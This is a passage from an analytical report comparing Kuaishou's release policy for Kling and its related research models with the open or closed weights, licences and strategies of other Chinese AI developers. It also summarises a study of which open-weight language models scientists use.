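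A developer loses most of that control when it releases a model's weights. Alibaba (2025) announced on 26 February 2025 that it had made four Wan 2.1 models freely available, the larger ones with 14 billion parameters. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that people were using Wan 2.1 to make pornography within a day of its release. Alibaba could have taken the files down, but it could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Users can also remove a filter that runs on their own computers, or train a model further on material its developer left out.

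Kuaishou therefore had a good safety argument for keeping Kling closed, but does not seem to have made it publicly. Its other releases also fit that argument poorly. A month after launching Kling, it released LivePortrait, an obvious tool for impersonation.

The commercial explanation fits better than safety, since it also accounts for KAT-Coder, a closed coding model with no special connection to faces or sexual content. If safety had been Kuaishou's main concern, LivePortrait would have been a strange thing to give away, because it animates real people's faces. Safety may still be an additional reason. LivePortrait needs a video of someone else's face to copy and changes little outside the head, while Kling can invent a whole scene from a sentence, so a company could reasonably release one and keep the other. Kuaishou also has more to lose from a scandal now that it sells Kling to film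 companies.

### ReCamMaster: how a closed model led to an open one

Kling's researchers publish a good deal even though the product is closed. *ReCamMaster* (Bai, Xia and colleagues, March 2025), for example, describes a model that re-films an existing video from a new camera path, so that a fixed shot of a dancer can become one that circles the dancer. Bai did the work as an intern at Kuaishou, and the other authors include Wan Pengfei and Zhang Di, who also co-wrote LivePortrait.

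The team started from what it called an internal text-to-video model, without saying how the model was related to Kling. Like Kolors, the internal model learns to remove noise from compressed codes. During training, it sees mixtures of a clean code z₀ and random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The mixture is the clean video at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The path between them is a straight line with direction ε − z₀, which the network learns to estimate from the mixture. To make a new video, the network starts with noise and follows the estimated direction backwards in small steps.

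ReCamMaster adds the original video and the new camera path. Bai and colleagues placed the original video's tokens before those of the new video, as if the two were one clip with twice as many frames. The model's attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, could then match each moment in the new video to the same moment in the original. In the team's tests, this worked better than two earlier methods, which stacked the two videos as extra channels or compared them in a separate layer. The drawback is that doubling the number of tokens roughly quadruples the computation needed to compare every token with every other.

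The model receives the camera path as twelve numbers per frame, nine for the camera's rotation and three for its position. It gets no such numbers for the original video and has to infer that camera's movement. The researchers left those numbers out because software that estimates camera movement from ordinary videos is often inaccurate.

The researchers trained only the internal model's attention layers and the small part that processes the camera path. They sometimes hid all of the original video, or all but its first frame, which taught the model to generate things the original camera had not captured.

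At first, outsiders could read about all this but not run it. On 18 March 2025, ReCamMaster was not yet fully open source, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Kuaishou Launches ReCamMaster Monocular Video Reframing Technology* (2025), and people could only submit videos for processing. A visitor to *ReCamMaster*'s Hugging Face page complained that the project's GitHub repository held three text files and no code. The developer who cited company policies was replying to this complaint, and also described ReCamMaster as "an internal model" and offered to process people's videos and email them the results. Researchers who wanted to compare their own methods with it could ask for help with larger batches.

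Kuaishou later released a different version of ReCamMaster. A third-party demo on Hugging Face downloads "ReCamMaster-Wan2.1" from KwaiVGI, one of the Kling Team's account names, and combines it with Alibaba's smallest Wan 2.1 model. By the ICCV computer vision conference in October 2025, Bai and colleagues were describing the code and dataset as open source in their slides.

| | Model in the paper | Public version |
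|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kuaishou's internal text-to-video model | Alibaba's Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B |
| Training steps | 10,000 | 20,000, judging by the file name |
| How outsiders use it | By sending videos to the team | By downloading the weights |

The two versions use the same method but different base models, so the public one may not match the paper's results. It is still usable, and ThinkDiffusion's *How ReCamMaster Makes Pro Level Camera Moves Easy for Everyone* explains how to run it in ComfyUI on a rented machine with at least 24 GB of memory.

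This route suggests that Kuaishou wants to protect its model weights more than its published techniques. *ReCamMaster* (2025) contains enough detail for a competitor to copy the technique, and its supplement outlines the design of the internal model. Kuaishou withheld that model's weights, which are harder to reproduce because training them takes a lot of data and computing power. It may also keep its most valuable techniques out of papers.

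### The dataset behind ReCamMaster

The team also released the training data it made for ReCamMaster. To learn how an event looks from different positions, a model needs several videos of it filmed at the same time. Filming enough of them with real cameras would be very expensive, so the researchers used Unreal Engine 5, a program for making video games. They put animated characters into virtual streets, offices and cafés and filmed each scene with ten virtual cameras.

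The resulting dataset, described in Hugging Face's *MultiCamVideo Dataset*, has 136,000 videos of 13,600 scenes. Each video lasts 5.4 seconds, for a total of about 204 hours, and the full download is 312 GB. The dataset includes the exact position of every camera, which real footage rarely does. Its characters come from only 66 human models and 93 animations, so a video model trained only on this data might struggle with unusual people or movements. Bai and colleagues tried to limit this problem by adding noise to the original video during training, which hides some of its artificial look.

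Other researchers have used the data to train their own models. *ReDirector* lists it as the training set for a model that re-films videos of any length and builds on another version of Wan 2.1. *Plenoptic Video Generation*, a 2026 paper from the CVPR computer vision conference, used 900 scenes from the data for one stage of training and also used the related SynCamVideo dataset. The data may be more useful to researchers than the ReCamMaster weights because it works with any base model and will not go out of date as quickly.

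### ShotStream and the reports without weights

A year after ReCamMaster, the team took a similar route with *ShotStream* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model for telling stories in several shots. Many video models generate all the frames together, so the user has to wait for the whole clip before changing anything. *ShotStream* generates the story in order, which lets the user type a new instruction while it is running. It stores information about earlier frames in two memories to keep people and places consistent from shot to shot.

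Small errors can build up when a model generates frames in order, because each new frame depends on the ones before it. To address this, the researchers trained the model on its own output. They also taught it to imitate a slower model using only four noise-removal steps. The model produces 16 frames a second on one Nvidia graphics card, which is slower than cinema's 24 but fast enough to watch the story as it unfolds.

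Luo and colleagues released the weights for *ShotStream* under Apache 2.0, along with the code for training and running the model. Like the public version of ReCamMaster, it is built on Alibaba's Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. In KlingAIResearch's README for the project, the team calls the release a "reference implementation" and says the original model used internal data. Outsiders can therefore follow the same training procedure but cannot repeat the original training exactly.

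ShotStream is more open than ReCamMaster was at first, since its weights and training code are both available. Neither release makes Kling itself more open, because both models depend on Alibaba's weights and include no part of the model that Kuaishou sells.

The Kling Team discloses less in technical reports on its own product features. *Kling-Avatar*, from September 2025, describes a system that makes a person in a picture speak or sing along with a recording. A language model plans the performance and guides a rough version of the whole video. A second stage generates detailed clips between the rough version's key frames. The team published the method but not the weights. Three months later, Kuaishou launched version 2.0 of Kling's commercial digital-human feature.

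## How does Kuaishou compare with other Chinese developers?

One way to compare developers is by whether they openly release the flagship models they sell. Kuaishou does not do so with either Kling or KAT-Coder. The table compares seven companies on this basis as of late 2026. A dash means that the company does not appear to sell a video generator.

| Developer | Best language model | Release and licence | Best video model | Release and licence |
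|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | KAT-Coder-V2.5 (coding) | Closed | Kling 4.0 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 Max | Open weights; licence unconfirmed | Wan 3.0 | Closed at launch in August |
| Tencent | Hy3 | Probably open weights; licence unconfirmed | HunyuanVideo 1.5 (2025) | Open weights; Tencent's own licence |
| ByteDance | Doubao (as of 2025) | Closed | Seedance 2.5 | Closed |
| MiniMax | M3 | Open weights; MiniMax's own licence | H3 | Open weights, minus two modules; MiniMax's own licence |
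| DeepSeek | V4 series | Open weights, at least for V4 Flash; MIT for its main 2025 models | – | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open weights after eleven days; new Moonshot licence | – | – |

*RealCLI* (2026), a test of AI agents that use the command line, describes Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3 as open-weight. For Hy3, it links to Tencent's official GitHub account, which suggests but does not prove a public release. ByteDance is the only other company in the table that keeps its best model closed in both categories.

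### Alibaba's video models: open, then closed

Alibaba is the closest comparison, because it sells a video generator that competes with Kling and has also released several others openly. It published Wan 2.1 in February 2025 under the Apache 2.0 license. *Wan* (Team Wan, 2025) says this openness was meant to help video producers and give academic researchers good models to build on. According to Alibaba Cloud, people had downloaded the Wan 2.1 models more than 5.4 million times by the time Wan 2.2 came out that July.

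Wan 2.2 was also released under Apache 2.0. Its largest version has 27 billion parameters, with 14 billion active at each step. A 5-billion-parameter version can make a five-second clip on one consumer graphics card in several minutes. In its *Wan* entry, the European Open Source AI Index found no explicit description of the training data, so Wan 2.2 is open-weight but not open source in the strict sense.

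After that, Alibaba stopped releasing its main video generators but went on releasing more specialised models:

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2025 | Wan 2.1 | Open |
| 28 July 2025 | Wan 2.2 | Open |
| 19 September 2025 | Wan2.2-Animate-14B, for animating characters | Open |
| About September 2025 | Wan 2.5 | Closed |
| About December 2025 | Wan 2.6 | Closed |
| 7 April 2026 | Wan 2.7 | Closed |
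| 17 July 2026 | Wan-Dancer-14B, for making people dance to music | Open |
| 6 August 2026 | Wan 3.0 (public beta) | Closed |
| 7 August 2026 | Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B, for animating characters | Open |

Some websites claim that Alibaba released part of Wan 2.7, or even all of Wan 3.0. The best evidence against this is a check of Alibaba's official Wan accounts on 20 August 2026, reported in Atlas Cloud's *Is Wan 3.0 Open Source?* (2026). The accounts held 27 model repositories on Hugging Face and six code repositories on GitHub, none with a version number above 2.2. Atlas Cloud sells access to closed models, so it benefits when people cannot download them, but anyone can repeat the check. Two academic papers are also evidence against the Wan 2.7 claim. *RAVEN-Eval* lists Wan 2.6 and 2.7 as closed, and *TREND-10K* (2026), which presents a dataset for judging video quality, also lists Wan 2.7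 as closed.

Wan 3.0's closed status is less certain. In October, *WorldCast* (2026), a paper on image and video generation, cited a GitHub repository for Wan 3.0 under the account AlibabaCloud-Official, but Alibaba published the code for earlier versions under Wan-Video. A GitHub repository can also contain only documentation, as ReCamMaster's did at first. The citation is therefore weak evidence of a release, and Wan 3.0 is best treated as closed unless its weights are found.

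### What Alibaba still gives away

The open model of 7 August works like LivePortrait, but for whole bodies. It takes a picture of a character and a video of someone moving, and makes the character copy the movements. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Wan-Animate-2* that earlier systems often reduced the video to a moving skeleton, which introduced errors, or compressed it and lost details such as hand movements.

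Their model looks at the driving video directly, as ReCamMaster does with its original video, but avoids comparing every token with every other. It keeps the driving video in a separate branch. Each token in the new video can look at all of the new video but only at the matching moment in the driving video. If each video has T time steps with P tokens in each, the number of comparisons between the two falls from

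(T × P)² to T × P²

With 20 time steps, the model makes one-twentieth as many of these comparisons.

Wang and colleagues wrote that closed platforms were pulling ahead of public models in character animation, and promised to release the base version of their own model. Alibaba released it, and Wan-AI's *Wan-Animate-2* page gives download instructions. NVIDIA's *Wan2.2-Animate-2-14B* page lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Atlas Cloud also found a faster, distilled version among the public files.

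Alibaba's video policy now looks a lot like Kuaishou's. Both companies sell their best generator as a service and give away tools for more specific tasks. Wan 3.0 costs between 0.3 and 1.2 yuan per second of video on Alibaba's own API, so a 30-second clip at the highest resolution costs 36 yuan.

Alibaba has openly released much more than Kuaishou, which has kept every version of Kling closed. Alibaba's Wan 2.1 and 2.2 are complete video generators that other developers can build on, and Kling's own researchers have done so.

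### Tencent and ByteDance

Tencent released HunyuanVideo, a video generator with 13 billion parameters, in December 2024. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Companies with more than 100 million monthly users must ask Tencent for permission. The English text of Kuaishou's Kolors licence has the same user limit but does not exclude any countries.

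Tencent released HunyuanVideo 1.5, the second generation of its video model, in November 2025. With 8.3 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on some consumer graphics cards. The release is weak evidence of how Tencent would treat a model that led the market. The model is a year old, and Tencent has since invested in Kling.

ByteDance's Seedance is closer to Kling, because ByteDance does not appear to have released the weights of any Seedance model. RAVEN-Eval lists Seedance 2 and a faster version of it as closed, and Seedance 2.5, from July 2026, is also closed.

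In 2025, ByteDance sold its main Doubao models as a service and released a smaller language model, Seed-OSS-36B, under Apache 2.0. Kuaishou similarly sells KAT-Coder as a service and releases smaller, related open models.

### MiniMax H3, a leading video model with open weights

MiniMax is the main exception among companies with a leading video model. Its Hailuo 2.3, announced in October 2025, was closed, according to *TREND-10K*. The company released the weights of its next flagship, H3, on the same day ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked H3 first for editing video, second for making video from text and third for animating an image.

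H3 generates clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo sound. Its main network has 33 billion parameters, and it uses Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model, to interpret requests. H3's developer, like Kuaishou, therefore relies on Alibaba's open weights.

MiniMax did not release everything. The hosted system works in three stages:

1. H3-Context-IR rewrites the user's text, pictures, clips and recordings as a detailed description of each shot.
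2. H3-Base turns that description into a video with 768 pixels on its shorter side.
3. H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the result back into the model, together with the original material, to make a sharper version.

Only the second stage is available for download. MiniMax offers the first stage, which the model card describes as "critical to the quality of the final output", through an API, and says it will release the third when it is ready. If Artificial Analysis tested the hosted system, the downloadable part may do worse by itself. H3 only partly passes the test, but it comes much closer than Kling or Wan 3.0.

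The licence also limits who can use H3. The Decoder reports that only companies with less than $20 million in revenue may use it commercially. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, the Hugging Face user Shinku quoted a clause that excludes the United States and the three territories that Tencent also excludes.

MiniMax has explained this publicly, so its reasons are clearer than Kuaishou's. In its *Any License Question Ask here!* thread, MiniMax says that rules on copyright and people's likenesses are still changing, and that it is in a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios over AI video. It offers the H3 API worldwide because it can block unlawful requests on its own servers.

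People in the excluded territories can apply for a separate licence. MiniMax says it reviews how each applicant plans to use the model, but someone replying in the thread told one user that applicants would get access automatically. Another user pointed out that the form required a company name, which a hobbyist might not have. Some complained that MiniMax had promoted H3 as an open release without making the restrictions clear.

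### Language models are usually more open

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026 and released the weights eleven days later, under a new licence instead of the modified MIT licence it had used for Kimi K2. The delay briefly made Moonshot the only seller, but the company still released its best model. DeepSeek has released its main models for years. It put R1 and V3.2, both from 2025, under the MIT licence, and *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, counts DeepSeek's V4 Flash as open-weight.

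Alibaba has become more open with its language models and less open with video. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 but openly released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 Max in August 2026. That same month, it launched its video model Wan 3.0 as a closed service. Some of its language models are still closed. *APIFlow-Bench* notes that Qwen's "Plus" models are available only through an API, and that its own launch post had wrongly called one of them open-weight.

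The most relevant comparison for KAT-Coder is with other coding models. *RealCLI* describes GLM 5.3 as an open coding model. Its developer, Z.ai, was formerly called Zhipu and made the language model inside Kolors. MiniMax's M3 is also aimed at coding, and its model card lists about 428 billion parameters and MiniMax's own licence.

### Is Kuaishou unusually closed?

Kuaishou's decision to keep Kling 4.0 closed is now fairly ordinary. It was easier to argue that Kuaishou was unusually closed in video, the area where it leads, in the summer of 2025, when Alibaba and Tencent were both releasing their video generators. Since then, Alibaba has closed four generations of Wan in a row, and ByteDance has kept Seedance closed. Kuaishou has also never released an old version of Kling, which is more unusual, although ByteDance seems to have made the same choice with Seedance.

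Kuaishou differs more from other Chinese developers in coding, where it does not lead. Several competitors release their strongest coding or language models, while Kuaishou releases weaker models related to KAT-Coder. One might expect a company that is trying to catch up to release more of its models to attract developers.

A second explanation is that developers generally keep their best video models closed and release their best language models. Alibaba is the best evidence for this, because it released Qwen3.8 Max and kept Wan 3.0 closed within the same month-long period. There are exceptions for both kinds of model. MiniMax released most of a leading video system, and the Israeli company Lightricks released the weights of its LTX-2.5 video model in August 2026. ByteDance and Kuaishou both keep their best language models closed. The second explanation is still better than the first, but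 it describes a tendency, and each company's business also matters.

The size of the models may explain part of the difference. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would take up 1.4 terabytes even if heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, so few of Moonshot's customers could run it themselves. H3's main network takes up about 66 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and its Qwen component needs about as much again. A film studio could run H3 on a handful of graphics cards and stop paying MiniMax. But rival cloud companies could host either model, so Kimi K3's size only protects Moonshot from losing customers who would otherwise run the model themselves.

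Legal risk is another likely reason. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the release of AI systems that could help attackers, and describes a private company's choice with a formula that also suits video:

U = π − χJ

Here U is what the company gains from a release policy, π is its profit, J is the expected harm to society and χ is the share of that harm the company pays for. A lawsuit raises χ. MiniMax faces one in the United States, and the licence for H3 excludes that country but allows use in most others. Video models also make it easy to copy a film character or a real person's face, so their developers probably expect to pay for a larger share of the harm than developers of language models do.

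For Kling, both terms probably favour keeping the weights closed, so the formula cannot show which matters more to Kuaishou.

### Which open models do scientists use?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models*, an August 2026 study by Zackary Okun Dunivin of the University of Stuttgart, measures how often scientists use different language models in their research. Dunivin searched 21.3 million papers for the names of 98 model families. Dunivin then used a small language model to determine whether the researchers had used each model or only mentioned it, and another to remove statements about using AI to help write the paper.

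This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. The small model was trained on 1,500 passages labelled by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it matched DeepSeek's labels on 89% of passages it had not seen. DeepSeek's labels matched hand-assigned labels on about 92% of 150 passages. Some papers will be in the wrong group, but errors of this size are unlikely to change the ranking of the most popular families.

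The table shows how many papers used each model family in the first half of 2026. Papers that used only one family better indicate what researchers choose for their own work, because many of the papers that used several were comparing models.

| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
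| Kimi (Moonshot) | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Other open-weight families | 7.0% | 31.2% |

Kimi's figure is low partly because papers take time to publish, and Kimi K3 came out after the study period. Among papers that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen.

Qwen's popularity does not show that scientists value openness in itself. After adjusting for date and subject, Dunivin estimated that among 2026 papers that used one model family, 37.1% of those with a lead or last author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Papers from Chinese institutions were slightly less likely to use other open-weight models, at 15.0% against 18.5%. If openness were the main attraction, researchers in China should have favoured those models too. These estimates are less reliable than the overall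 shares because Dunivin could find an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen.

The paper does not name any Kuaishou model. If the full list of families includes one, its share is included in the 7.0% and 31.2% for other open-weight families. The study leaves out image and video generators, so it does not measure the use of LivePortrait or Kolors, two of Kuaishou's best-known releases.

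Kuaishou would probably have a small share in any case. Most of its recent open language models are versions of Qwen with further training, so researchers who need a general starting point can use Qwen directly. Some use of Kuaishou's models may count towards Alibaba's total, because a paper that tested Klear-Reasoner-8B would probably mention the model's base, Qwen3-8B, and the search could record that as a use of Qwen.
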